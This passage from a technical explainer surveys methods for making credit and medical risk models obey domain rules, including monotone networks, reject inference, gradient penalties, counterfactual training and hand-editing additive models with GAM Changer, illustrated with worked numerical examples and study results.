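The rules did not reduce AUC in any of the three cases, but they changed how the models scored people. In the earlier credit example, a borrower with one debt in each stage of lateness lets the least overdue one pass 60 days. In the additive model with only individual and weak pairwise rules, this lowered the late debts' contribution to the log odds from 3.9 to 3.4. In the new model, it raises the contribution from 3.1 to 3.2, so the borrower no longer gains by waiting.

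In the reoffending data, the additive network without rules added 0.41 to the log odds for one felony but only 0.37 for three. It added 0.65 for one felony and one misdemeanour. Chen and Ye's model added 0.53 for one felony and one misdemeanour, 0.54 for two felonies and 0.56 for three. These values follow the rules, but they barely differ between defendants with two or more offences of this kind.

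The heart-failure data cover only 299 patients. Chen and Ye required anaemia, high blood pressure and diabetes each to matter at least as much as smoking. All four features are yes-or-no, so the model did not need to group them. Without these rules, the additive network predicted better survival for patients with high blood pressure or diabetes. With the rules, the error rate fell from 18.9% to 17.6%, which would correspond to 14 and 13 mistakes among 74 test patients. A difference of one patient is too little evidence that the rules improved accuracy. Treatment might explain the apparent benefit of high blood pressure, as it did for asthma, so the rules alone do not establish that the corrected model is right.

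Chen and Ye acknowledge that they cannot yet certify all three types of rule. But the developer can check every combination of a small group of counts. Three counts that each range from zero to two have only 27 combinations, and the values Chen and Ye report for these obey the rules.

The recoding of late-payment counts described for boosted trees also works with any network that is monotone by design, and it needs no penalty.

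### A recurrent model for payment histories

A lender may have a borrower's balances or utilisation for every month instead of a few totals. A recurrent network processes such a history one month at a time and carries a summary forward. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, by Yew Lee Tan, requires that a higher exposure in any month, such as a larger balance, never lower the final score. The model keeps two numbers:

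eₜ = αeₜ₋₁ + g₁(xₜ), with 0 < α < 1

mₜ = max(mₜ₋₁, g₂(xₜ))

The exposure in month t is xₜ. The value e is a weighted sum of past exposure in which older months count less, and α determines how quickly their influence declines. The value m is a running maximum, so the effect of a severe month never fades. The score is F(e, m) after the last month. The functions g₁, g₂ and F must never fall as their inputs rise, and each can be a simple formula or a network with non-negative weights.

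Of the two borrowers from an earlier section, the first owed $1,000, $2,000 and then $4,000, and the second owed $4,000 throughout. If α is 0.5, both g functions leave their input unchanged and e starts at zero, then e, in thousands of dollars, goes from 1 to 2.5 to 5.25 for the first borrower and from 4 to 6 to 7 for the second. Both end with a maximum of 4, and the second borrower's e is higher, so the second borrower cannot get a lower score than the first.

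Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, proves this for any two histories x and x′ in which x′ is at least as high as x in every month:

1. Both histories start with the same e. If e for x is no higher than e′ for x′ after one month, then αe + g₁(x) ≤ αe′ + g₁(x′) in the next month, because α is positive and g₁ never falls. By induction, this holds for every later month.
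2. The same argument applies to m, because a maximum cannot fall when either of its inputs rises.
3. Since e and m are both at least as high for x′ and F never falls, the score for x′ is at least as high too.

The proof also covers a common way to estimate uncertainty, which is to run the network many times while randomly switching off some of its weights. Each run multiplies the non-negative weights by zero or a positive number, so the network remains monotone.

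A later extension lets α, the share of e that the model keeps each month, depend on economic conditions such as unemployment. This relationship can take any shape, because a borrower's balance does not change the national unemployment rate. But α must not fall as the borrower's own exposure rises, or borrowing more could lower the estimated risk. For example, suppose e is 10, and α is 0.9 after a month with zero exposure but 0.5 after a month with an exposure of 1. The next value of e is 9 with zero exposure but only 5 + 1 = 6 with an exposure of 1.

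The drawback of this guarantee, as described earlier, is that the model cannot use a growing debt as a warning sign. If the score feeds into another model, that model must be monotone in the score as well.

Constrained boosted trees provide the same guarantee when given hand-made summaries such as average and maximum balances. The recurrent model can also learn how quickly the influence of older months should decline, which improved accuracy most when the rest of the scoring system was tightly restricted.

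### Choosing an approach

For ordinary tables of applicant data, a lender that already uses constrained boosted trees has little reason to switch to a neural network. XGBoost's accuracy on the loan data was 1.7 percentage points below the best network's in Sartor and colleagues' table. That gap may be worth investigating, but a lender should repeat the comparison on its own data with both models carefully tuned. A network is more useful when the inputs include sequences or images. Liu and colleagues combined chest X-rays with age and the number of follow-up examinations, and applied rules to the latter two. Training the image-processing layers together with the rest of the network raised its accuracy from 62.3% to 66.3%. XGBoost, which had to use fixed image features, reached 64.4%.

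If a network has to obey rules for single features, a design that guarantees them is the best starting point. Designs introduced since 2023 lose little or no accuracy in published comparisons, and the guarantee still holds after retraining. Plain ReLU units with non-negative weights can produce only convex curves, so a developer who needs other shapes would do better with one of these newer designs or a smooth min-max network.

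Penalties are better for rules that no available design can express, such as a pairwise rule between features in different units. The developer should then certify the network or, if the features have few possible values, test every combination of values. When neither is feasible, the network may still have violations that random tests miss, as Alif and Afrin's penalty-trained networks did.

Whichever method they use, the developer still has to constrain correlated features together, as with boosted trees.

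## Changing the data or training on corrected explanations

A constraint makes a model follow a rule regardless of what is in the training data, but it cannot supply facts missing from the data. If the data are at fault, the developer should fix them first and then decide whether enforcing the rule still requires a constraint.

### Codes, labels and missing variables

Errors in how the data were coded are the easiest to repair. In the pneumonia data, for example, if unrecorded breathing rates are given their own code, the model no longer learns from them that a patient who has stopped breathing is low-risk.

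Labels may also need correcting. If payment pauses hid defaults, the developer can leave out the affected loans or count defaults again after the pauses end. Even a correct label can mislead, because a lower score can itself make default more likely. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) estimates that this effect accounts for at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default among people with earlier negative marks on their credit files.

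Collecting a missing variable can correct the direction of an estimated effect, as recording the employer's reference would in the earlier lending example. But the loan officers in that example refused everyone with a missed payment and no good reference, so the data would still include none of these applicants. An additive model would estimate their risk at about 17%, while the true figure is 20%.

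### Outcomes for refused applicants

The missing group can be most of the applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 53,367 loans that the online lender LendingClub issued in 2012 and 337,277 applications that it rejected. LendingClub's files for issued loans and rejected applications also record some fields differently. The amount listed for an issued loan may reflect a reduction by the credit department, while a rejected application shows the full amount requested. A developer who merges the files without correcting for this adds a new data-coding error.

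One remedy is to reweight the approved borrowers so that they resemble all applicants. Each borrower with features x gets the weight

w(x) = p(x among all applicants) / p(x among approved applicants)

Suppose the data do not include the employer's reference. The officers approved everyone without a missed payment and half of those with one, so reweighting counts each approved borrower with a missed payment twice. This leaves that group's default rate at 6%, against 8% for borrowers without a missed payment, so a missed payment still appears to lower the risk of default. Recording the reference does not solve the problem, because no one with a missed payment was approved without a reference, which leaves no borrowers of that kind to reweight. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) states that, in general, reweighting can correct the bias only if the recorded features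 explain who was approved.

The alternative is reject inference, which assigns outcomes to the refused applicants. In a version called parceling, the lender groups them by score and assumes a default rate for each group, usually higher than the rate among approved borrowers with similar scores. Suppose the lender in the example assumes that refused applicants with a missed payment default k times as often as approved ones. The estimated default rate for everyone with a missed payment is then

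(6% + k × 6%) / 2

This is above 8% only if k is greater than about 1.7. The true value of k is 3.3, but the lender can't determine this from its data, so the direction of the effect depends on the value it assumes.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about real data from a German bank, which accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and recorded 169 defaults. Its explanation is that the data do not identify what reject inference is supposed to correct.

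Kozodoi and colleagues could test these remedies unusually well because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those the company accepted in the usual way. The table shows how models trained with different remedies performed on the random sample. The last column shows the share of bad loans if the lender approves the best-scoring 20% to 40% of applicants.

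| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Brier score | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 0.182 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as bad | 0.668 | 0.235 | 31.4% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 0.184 | 23.5% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 0.180 | 24.0% |
| Heckman model | 0.803 | 0.183 | 23.8% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 0.176 | 22.1% |

The last method, their own, sets aside the refused applicants who are least like the approved ones, since any guess about them would be unreliable, and those who are most like the approved ones, since they add little. A logistic regression then labels some of the remaining applicants, only where its predictions are confident, and boosted trees learn from the enlarged dataset. The process repeats until performance stops improving.

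Even this method prevented fewer than two bad loans in a hundred, and five of the nine remedies that Kozodoi and colleagues tested ranked below ignoring refused applicants. They found that correcting the evaluation helped more. Testing only on accepted borrowers typically misestimated AUC by 0.12, and their method of including refused applicants reduced the error to 0.01.

The Heckman model estimates the approval decision along with the risk of default. In simulations, it did better than self-learning when loan officers used information the model lacked to overrule the score in more than 20% of cases. A lender whose officers rely on references may therefore do better with the Heckman model than the table suggests.

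These tests measured predictive performance, so they give little evidence about whether the remedies remove conflicts with domain principles. The exception is a simulation in which self-learning moved the estimated feature effects partway towards those of a model trained on everyone's outcomes.

*Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025) also limits labeling to refused applicants who resemble known cases and whose predictions are confident. Its companion, *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, reports a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and performance on a measure designed for reject inference.

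Repeated retraining can also hide failure. In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that accuracy can rise from one round to the next while recall, the share of defaulters that the model catches, collapses. If 95 of every 100 borrowers repay, a model that approves everyone is 95% accurate but catches no defaulters. Instead, they propose controlled exploration, which needs no statistical assumptions. Lending to a small random sample, as Monedo did, is the most direct way to learn whether refused applicants would repay, but the lender must accept extra losses.

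### Adding examples that express a rule

If no real cases are available, the developer can create artificial ones that express what specialists know. *FROTE* (Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022), short for feedback rule-based oversampling technique, does this using rules and works with any learning algorithm. Each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, the outcome is this". A rule can also give probabilities, such as "if an applicant has a missed payment and no reference, they default with a probability of 20%".

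The rules must not contradict one another. Where two of them overlap and disagree, the developer can exclude the overlap from both, average their probabilities there, or ask the experts to agree. The method then works as follows:

1. If permitted, relabel or remove existing records that contradict the rules.
2. Select records that match a rule. If fewer than six match, drop conditions from the rule until enough do.
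3. For each selected record, pick one of its five nearest neighbours and create a new record between the two. Numerical features get a random value between theirs, and categories get the most common value among the neighbours. Adjust the new record where necessary so that it satisfies the complete rule, and take its label from the rule.
4. Retrain the model. Keep the new records only if they improve a score that gives equal weight to agreement with the rules and to performance on records outside them.
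5. Repeat until the new records number half as many as the original ones, or for at most 200 rounds.

In the example with references, no approved borrower has both a missed payment and a missing reference. The method would drop one of these conditions, perhaps the missing reference, and start from borrowers with a missed payment and a good reference. It would then change the reference to "none" in the new records. The other features in those records would still come from people the officers approved, so the new records may look better than those of real refused applicants.

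Alkan and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and boosted trees on eight public datasets. Adding records improved on relabelling alone. The benefit was largest when the training data contained few or no cases covered by the rules, and logistic regression gained the most. But many gains were small. With randomly selected starting records, the average improvement over the starting dataset ranged from zero to 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1. In every combination of dataset and model, results varied by more than the average gain.

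They also compared the method with Overlay, which leaves the model unchanged and corrects its inputs or outputs afterwards. For logistic regression on breast-cancer data, the new method raised the combined score by 0.030. The version of Overlay that always gives the rule's answer lowered it by 0.237, mainly because it performed worse on cases the rules don't cover.

Alkan and colleagues extracted the rules in these experiments from a model and altered them at random, rather than getting them from specialists. They then counted a prediction as correct if it agreed with the altered rule. The results therefore show how well a model can learn a new rule, but not whether real experts' rules would improve its decisions. If the experts are unsure, probabilistic labels can limit the damage from a wrong rule. Adding more records eventually lowers overall performance more than it raises agreement with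 the rule.

A rule of this kind assigns an outcome to a group of cases, so it cannot directly express "one more late payment never lowers the risk", which compares two cases. A developer could approximate this requirement by copying records, adding a late payment to each copy, and giving the copy a probability of default at least as high as the original's. The retrained model may still violate the requirement on other records.

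### Dropping a feature

Deleting the feature that causes a conflict is quick and removes the unwanted term from every plot. It works if no other feature carries the same information. Otherwise, the model can reproduce much of the effect from the remaining features.

Suppose a linear model lowers the estimated risk of death by five percentage points for patients with asthma and gives no weight to whether they use an inhaler. With invented figures, 80% of inhaler users have asthma, compared with 5% of other patients. If the developer deletes asthma and refits the model, the effect of using an inhaler becomes

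−5 × (0.80 − 0.05) = −3.75 percentage points

The model still gives inhaler users with asthma three-quarters of their false reduction in risk, and it now gives the same reduction to the 20% of inhaler users without asthma. The fault is also harder to find, because a doctor who searches the model for asthma will see nothing. This is one reason Caruana advises keeping suspect features until the developer has seen how the model uses them.

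Some features should be left out for ethical reasons. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, for example, drops age and the number of dependants from the Give Me Some Credit data. The developer can check how much information about a deleted feature remains by training a second model to predict it from the other features. If that model predicts age well, the credit model can still treat older and younger applicants differently.

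### Penalising the wrong reasons

A developer can also keep a suspect feature and penalise the model for relying on it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a way to do this for neural networks. An expert marks which features should be irrelevant to which cases, and Aₙⱼ is 1 if feature j should be irrelevant to case n and 0 otherwise. For a model that estimates a probability of default pₙ, training minimises

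Σₙ error(n) + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ [ Aₙⱼ × ∂(log pₙ + log(1 − pₙ)) / ∂xₙⱼ ]² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term is the usual prediction error, and the last keeps the network's weights θ small. The middle term uses input gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly. It is zero if slight changes to the marked features don't affect the output, and λ₁ sets its importance.

With two possible outcomes, the gradient in the middle term equals (1 − 2p) times the slope of the log odds. If a marked feature has a slope of 0.5, the term is 0.4² = 0.16 for an applicant with a risk of 10%, but zero for one with a risk of 50%. A classifier with a cutoff of 50% therefore gets no correction for applicants at the cutoff, where the feature could decide the outcome. The problem is smaller for a lender with a cutoff of 10%, and penalising the slope of the log odds directly would avoid it. Ross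 and colleagues chose log probabilities because they worked best in practice.

The penalty suits cases where a feature should have no influence on the prediction. It is less suitable for asthma, which doctors consider dangerous, because marking asthma as irrelevant would push its effect towards zero. A rule about the direction of a feature's effect needs a monotonicity penalty or constraint instead.

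Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on data with planted faults. In one dataset, images of handwritten digits had a grey square in a corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. When the penalty covered the squares, test accuracy returned to about the 96% that the same network achieved on normal images. They also added iris-flower measurements to breast-cancer records. Removing these measurements at test time reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81% but hardly affected a network trained with the penalty.

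In both cases, the researchers knew exactly which features were misleading because they had planted them. A credit officer would usually be less certain. The developer also cannot choose λ₁ by validation accuracy if the validation data contain the same fault, because a model that exploits the fault would score best. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the error and the penalty about equal. If λ₁ is far too high, the model does no better than guessing.

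### Corrections between rounds

Experts rarely know all of a model's mistakes in advance, so researchers built the penalty into a loop called explanatory interactive learning. The model makes predictions, the software explains some of them, and a person marks the features that should not have mattered. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) describes a version in which these marks become the values of A for the next round of training. The person then examines new explanations and repeats the process until they find nothing more to correct.

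The number of corrections needed depends on how training uses them. On a set of small coloured images, Ross and colleagues had to mark about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, to make a network switch from one valid rule to another. When every training batch included some marked examples, 50 were enough.

When nobody knows which explanation is right, the method can also produce alternatives for an expert to choose from. The developer trains a model, marks the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trains another model that has to rely on different features. On the images with grey squares, the second network recovered normal accuracy without anyone marking the squares, but some later networks used them again.

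The loop depends on people noticing bad explanations, which most of the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues tested failed to do.

### Tests of penalties since 2025

*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies five penalties meant to stop models from using shortcuts, which are features that predict the outcome in the training data but not elsewhere. One penalty pushes a feature's weight towards zero unless experts recognise the feature as a cause. In the paper's setting, nobody can tell which of the penalised features are shortcuts and which are causes that the experts overlooked.

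The expert-based penalty can provably increase a shortcut's weight. The lasso, which penalises the absolute size of each weight, can do the same. If a shortcut and a real cause are perfectly correlated, the lasso may give all the weight to the shortcut.

Hong and colleagues conclude that a ridge penalty, which penalises squared weights, always reduces the effect of shortcuts. Their proof sketch shows this for certain combinations of features, but the penalty can still increase the weight on an individual shortcut. Suppose an outcome equals a real cause, the shortcut has a correlation of 0.9 with that cause, and both have a variance of 1. With plenty of data, ordinary regression gives the cause a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0. A ridge penalty of 0.1 changes these to about 0.73 and 0.23, so the model starts using the shortcut. Hong and colleagues warn that ridge penalties also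 suppress valid features. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, models could still exploit misleading information after training with penalties.

An expert who marks a known shortcut avoids some of this difficulty, because the penalty then applies only to that feature. But the model can still use an unmarked feature that carries the same information. *DREG* (2026) raises the separate concern that input gradients can look normal while layers inside the network distort the data. However, it tested gradient penalties only as a general aid to training, without marks from experts.

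### Counterfactual training

*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactuals during training to make a network's explanations more realistic and easier to act on. Ordinary counterfactual methods search for such explanations after a model has been trained, whereas this method changes the network itself so that the search is more likely to find them.

In each round, the software selects some training records and searches for changes that would give them a different outcome. It pairs each resulting counterfactual x′ with a real record x⁺ that has the desired outcome. The network then minimises

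prediction error + λ₁ [M(x′) − M(x⁺)] + λ₂ (adversarial error) + λ₃ [M(x⁺)² + M(x′)²]

M is the network's raw score for the desired outcome. The second term lowers the score of the counterfactual and raises the score of the real record. For example, if a search finds that extra late payments would get a refused applicant approved, training lowers the score of the changed record, because approved borrowers rarely have such records. As the counterfactuals become more realistic, the two parts of the term balance out.

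The adversarial error uses unfinished counterfactuals, in which no feature has changed by more than a small amount. The network learns to keep its original prediction for them, so tiny changes are less likely to alter it. The final term prevents the scores from growing without limit.

Applicants cannot control some features, such as age. To protect such a feature, the software copies its value from the counterfactual to the real record before calculating the second term. The two records then have the same age, so this term does not train the network to rely more on age. It can still increase the influence of other features, which makes age relatively less important. Altmeyer and colleagues prove this only for linear classifiers, and assume that the features are independent and normally distributed within each class.

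They compared the method with ordinary training on nine datasets, using a small network with one hidden layer. They measured implausibility in two ways, by averaging the distances between the counterfactuals and real records that have the desired outcome, and by comparing the two groups as a whole. Cost is the total change a counterfactual requires when some features are protected. The table shows the results for seven of the datasets, with an asterisk where the difference was not statistically significant.

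| Data | Implausibility (distance) | Implausibility (whole group) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial circles | −59% | −94% | −43% |
| Artificial overlapping clusters | +2%* | +28%* | −41% |
| American incomes | 0%* | −34% | −4%* |
| California housing | −11% | −63% | −44% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | −10% | −50% | +18% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −25% | −66% |
| Handwritten digits | −6% | +70%* | +35% |

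The paper's headline figure, a drop in implausibility of up to 90%, comes from one measure on the artificial circles dataset. On the two credit datasets, implausibility fell by about 10% on one measure and by 25% to 50% on the other.

These figures cover only successful searches. On the Taiwanese data with age protected, every search reached the desired outcome after ordinary training, but only 74% did after counterfactual training. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that longer searches would succeed more often, but part of the apparent improvement could still come from leaving out the difficult cases.

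The results for protecting age are also mixed. On the Taiwanese data, age lost all its measured influence, but advice with age protected required changes that were 18% larger. On Give Me Some Credit, the required changes became 66% smaller, but the measured influence of age rose from 0.16 to 0.71. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for this rise, including data that violate the assumptions of their proof and an unsuitable baseline for the measure. A lender should therefore measure a protected feature's influence directly, because it can rise even when the advice requires smaller changes.

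Accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changed, except on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where it fell substantially. Altmeyer and colleagues think meaningless associations inflated the ordinary network's accuracy there, because that accuracy dropped quickly when the inputs were altered slightly. But the unaltered test inputs were real records, so a lender would still need to find out which borrowers the new model misjudges. The networks also became much more resistant to small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs. Training takes longer, although using the method only in the second half of training also worked.

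Realistic counterfactuals can still violate domain principles. Counterfactual training compares advice with the lender's own records, so in the example with references it could preserve the false impression that missed payments are safe.

### Correct explanations with the old behaviour

None of these methods guarantees that the model will follow a rule, and a model can satisfy a correction to its explanations without changing its predictions. For example, if an expert marks credit utilisation as irrelevant but leaves the balance and the limit unmarked, the network can calculate utilisation from them. Its gradient for the utilisation feature is then zero, but its predictions can be the same as before.

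Training on SHAP values has a similar weakness. In the four-cell example, a late payment gets a positive share at both levels of utilisation. A penalty on negative shares for late payments would therefore leave the model unchanged, including its violation for everyone with high utilisation.

The developer should therefore test the retrained model in a way that training did not reward. After counterfactual training, a low rate of strange advice from the same search method is weak evidence, because the network learned to avoid it. Comparing the model's predictions for pairs of applications is a better test. If the rule must hold for every applicant, the developer can train a constrained model on the corrected data. The constraint guarantees the direction of the effect, and the model learns its size from the data.

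## Editing a trained model by hand

The corrections described so far all involve retraining the model. A developer can also edit a finished additive model by hand, because it stores each feature's curve as a table. The training software divides the feature's range into bins, and the table lists how much each bin adds to the log odds. Suppose the entries for late payments are −0.3 for none, 0.4 for one and 0.2 for two or more. Replacing 0.2 with 0.4 raises the log odds of every borrower with two or more late payments by 0.2, so an estimate of 10% becomes 12%. Other borrowers' estimates don't change. Boosted trees have no single entry to edit like this.

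### GAM Changer

In 2022, Zijie Wang and colleagues presented GAM Changer, an editor for generalised additive models, in *Interpretability, Then What?*. The user selects part of a curve on the screen and can then:

- drag the selected values up or down
- replace them with a straight line
- give them all the value at the left end, the value at the right end or the average
- make them rise or fall throughout, with as little change as possible
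- delete their effect by setting them to zero.

After each edit, one panel shows the new accuracy for everyone, for the people in the selected range, or for a group such as women. A second panel compares the affected people with the rest of the data and lists the features on which they differ, starting with the largest difference. A third saves a copy of the model with the time and a message, so the user can return to any earlier version. The user must confirm every edit before saving the final model.

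The team used the tool on the additive model of pneumonia deaths, in which estimated risk fell sharply after age 100. They raised the risk estimate for the oldest patients to match that of slightly younger ones. The edit affected 28 of 5,000 sampled patients and made the model wrongly predict death for two of them, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The second panel showed that the 28 were disproportionately women. The team also replaced the jump at age 86 with a gradual rise from 81 to 87, and set the effect of asthma to zero. They called this last edit conservative because asthmatic patients may need a higher estimate than average.

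A physician on the team edited a second model, which predicted which children would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was trained on data from 26,564 children at a large hospital. The physician removed a peak in risk at 96°F, because a child at 95°F should not be safer than one at 96°F. To remove dips in risk at fast breathing rates, the physician used the monotone tool instead of a straight line, which would also have erased a plateau at rates common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who seldom need sepsis treatment. The physician raised the risk at very low blood pressures, even though many of those readings were probably errors, because false alarms were preferable to missed cases.

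The outcome in these data was whether a child received treatment, not whether the child needed it, so accuracy on the hospital's records is not enough to determine whether the edits made the model safer. The team planned to adapt the edited model for use in a large hospital and study its performance there.

### Seven data scientists and a loan model

Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists, four of them in finance, to edit a model of loan repayment for about an hour each. All seven had seen counterintuitive patterns in their own work, and most already corrected them in other ways. One removed features that looked wrong to specialists, another trained many models and picked one with the expected trends, and a third used an automatic process to smooth curves and make them monotone. Two said they had to remove such patterns because American lenders must explain refusals to applicants.

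The participants rated the tool 6.1 out of 7 for ease of use and gave it full marks for enjoyment, but they disagreed about how to edit the model. In the loan model, the estimated chance of repayment rose as debt went from 0% to 3% of income, stayed level until 8%, and then fell. The researchers suggested raising the estimate for people with very little debt. Five participants thought the original pattern made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the estimate anyway. One expected other features, such as the number of open accounts, to reflect inexperience, and the other did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third left the rise in place, and a fourth would not have changed it without asking finance experts.

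One participant considered retraining more objective than editing by hand. Another worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The study recruited volunteers through the issue board of the software library that produces these models. It measured how they liked the tool, so it gives little evidence about whether their edits improved the model.

### Automatic repair of a curve

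GAM Changer's monotone tool uses isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never falls. If fₖ is the old value in bin k and wₖ is the number of records in that bin, the new values gₖ minimise

Σₖ wₖ(gₖ − fₖ)² subject to g₁ ≤ g₂ ≤ g₃ ≤ …

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm solves this by averaging neighbours that are in the wrong order. Suppose a curve has the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, with equal weights:

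1. The first two values are in the right order, so they stay as they are.
2. The third value, 0.3, is below 0.4, so both become 0.35.
3. The new value is still above 0.1, and 0.6 is above 0.35, so the algorithm stops.

The result is 0.1, 0.35, 0.35, 0.6. If the last value had been 0.2, it would have been below 0.35, and the algorithm would have averaged the last three values to 0.3. Weighting each bin by its number of borrowers keeps the average closer to the values of the bins with the most data. If the bin at 0.4 had 900 borrowers and the bin at 0.3 had 100, their average would be 0.39.

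*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) notes that the repaired curve has the smallest squared difference from the original of any monotone curve. If the true relationship is monotone, the repair brings the estimate closer to it, or at least no further away, according to *Improving Point and Interval Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement* (2008). But the repaired curve can still be far from the truth. If the values are 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 when they should be rising, all four become 0.35, and the feature no longer affects the model's predictions.

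InterpretML, the library behind these models, includes a function for this repair. By default, the function infers the direction from a correlation, so it may enforce the wrong direction if most of a curve runs the wrong way. It also does not change two-feature terms. If a late payment adds 0.1 on its own curve but a term shared with utilisation subtracts 0.3 when utilisation is high, the predicted risk still falls for those borrowers. The documentation advises leaving such terms out of the model when a feature must be monotone everywhere.

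### Repairing a black box from outside

*Prediction Rule Reshaping* (Bonakdarpour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018) applies the same averaging to any model's predictions. For each applicant, the method makes one copy of the application for each observed number of late payments, runs the model on the copies, and averages neighbouring predictions that are in the wrong order. The applicant then receives the repaired prediction for their actual number of late payments. In the four-cell example, applicants with high utilisation would get 0.38, as they did from the constrained tree, instead of 0.40 or 0.36.

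The researchers report no loss of accuracy on four datasets, but the method requires many predictions from the model. With 10,000 records and six rules, it could need 600 million, although far fewer if the features have few distinct values. The method doesn't change the black box, so the lender has to repeat the calculation for each new applicant.

With more than one rule, the repair can also leave violations between applicants. Suppose the lender in the four-cell example also requires that higher utilisation never lower the predicted risk. Each applicant now has two sequences of predictions, and their own prediction counts twice because it belongs to both. If the method tries each value once, an applicant with high utilisation gets (2 × 0.40 + 0.36) / 3 = 0.387 without a late payment and (0.40 + 2 × 0.36) / 3 = 0.373 with one. Each applicant's own sequences are in order, but the applicant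 with the late payment still has the lower predicted risk.

Guaranteeing monotonicity for every possible input takes much more computation. Gergatsouli, Lucier and Tzamos (2020), in *Black-box Methods for Restoring Monotonicity*, study repairs that cannot raise a value above the highest one the original function reaches at any smaller input. They prove that, in the worst case, either the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features or the repair can destroy most of the function's average value. Their alternative that takes the least computation makes only the average effect of each feature monotone. The four-cell model already meets that condition for late payments, as its partial dependence curve showed.

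If the lender can access the trees in a random forest, a better option is to adjust the leaf values inside each tree, a method Bonakdarpour and colleagues also propose. This makes the forest monotone for every input without further queries.

### Editing compared with retraining

Editing a trained model leaves the effects of other features unchanged, so it cannot push an unwanted pattern into a correlated feature, as retraining can. In the inhaler example, setting asthma's effect to zero in the finished model would have left the effect of inhaler use unchanged, at zero.

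However, the trained model may already have divided the pattern between features. Garve trained an additive model on data with a duplicated column and found that each copy had half the importance. If such a model wrongly subtracts 0.6 from the log odds, flattening one copy's curve removes only 0.3 of that, so the developer also has to find and edit the other copy. For the same reason, editing the asthma curve leaves the suspicious curves for chronic lung disease and chest pain unchanged.

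The model's other effects can also fit poorly with an edited curve, because they were trained to work alongside the original. Retraining would let them adjust. Garve objected that editing only changes the model's outputs, much like replacing every negative prediction with zero. Another user in the same discussion pointed out that when a curve takes a large step in the wrong direction, a smoothing method cannot determine which side of the step is wrong.

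InterpretML's developers advise editing after training, with only two exceptions: investigation, and processes known to be monotone, such as some physical systems. For a lender, editing makes most sense when one or two curves are wrong and the developer can check the correlated features by eye. A lender with rules for nearly every feature is better off retraining so that the whole model can adjust.

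In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) approximate the Rashomon set of additive models, those that fit the training data nearly as well as the best one. When a user draws a new curve, the software finds the closest model in that set, which may change other curves too. In a diabetes model, removing a jump in the blood-pressure curve, as one user requested, would have taken the model outside the set, so the software only made the jump smaller. This protects accuracy but may not give users the exact curve they drew. A developer who needs a monotone curve can require one exactly, and in the same example the software found one in 0.04 seconds.

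### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) shows how much accuracy a model can lose when it is edited. The study used an additive model to predict where the ground moved sideways in the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The model predicted a lower risk where groundwater was very shallow, although waterlogged ground should move more easily. Only 21 training sites had groundwater less than 0.7 metres down, and the ground had moved at two of them.

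The researchers kept the plausible parts of the curves for groundwater and strength of shaking, and fitted smooth monotone curves through them. They replaced the curve for distance to the nearest river with a single step. For the two-feature terms, they added the new curves together, rescaled the result, and replaced the original with it wherever the two differed by more than 40% of the term's range.

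The edited model followed physical expectations more closely but predicted less well:

| Test result | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| False alarms, as a share of all sites | 6.9% | 12.2% |

The edits corrected 56 predictions and made 109 correct ones wrong. One of these 109 was for a site near the river that had shaken hard without moving. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original model was right about this site for the wrong reason. They suspect the ground held because of its soil type, which their data don't include. They consider the loss of accuracy acceptable. But if soil type is the cause, recording it would be a better correction than redrawing the curves. Until then, users of the edited model have to accept nearly twice as many false alarms.

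Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, edited a model to change what it detects. They wanted to find overshooting tops, the domes of cloud that rise above severe thunderstorms, but their labels marked a wider class of storm activity. They flattened a spike in the curve for brightness and adjusted the curve for cloud texture so that slight texture made a detection less likely. They could not use the labels to measure how well the edited model found overshooting tops. A lender has the same difficulty if it edits a model because the labels record something other than what it wants to predict.

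Further checks linked the spike to small, low clouds and darker areas rather than to shadows, their first explanation. They also found that too much fine-tuning made the model perform worse. They therefore advise making the first edits on training data before checking a validation set, avoiding major changes based on a single case, and consulting specialists.

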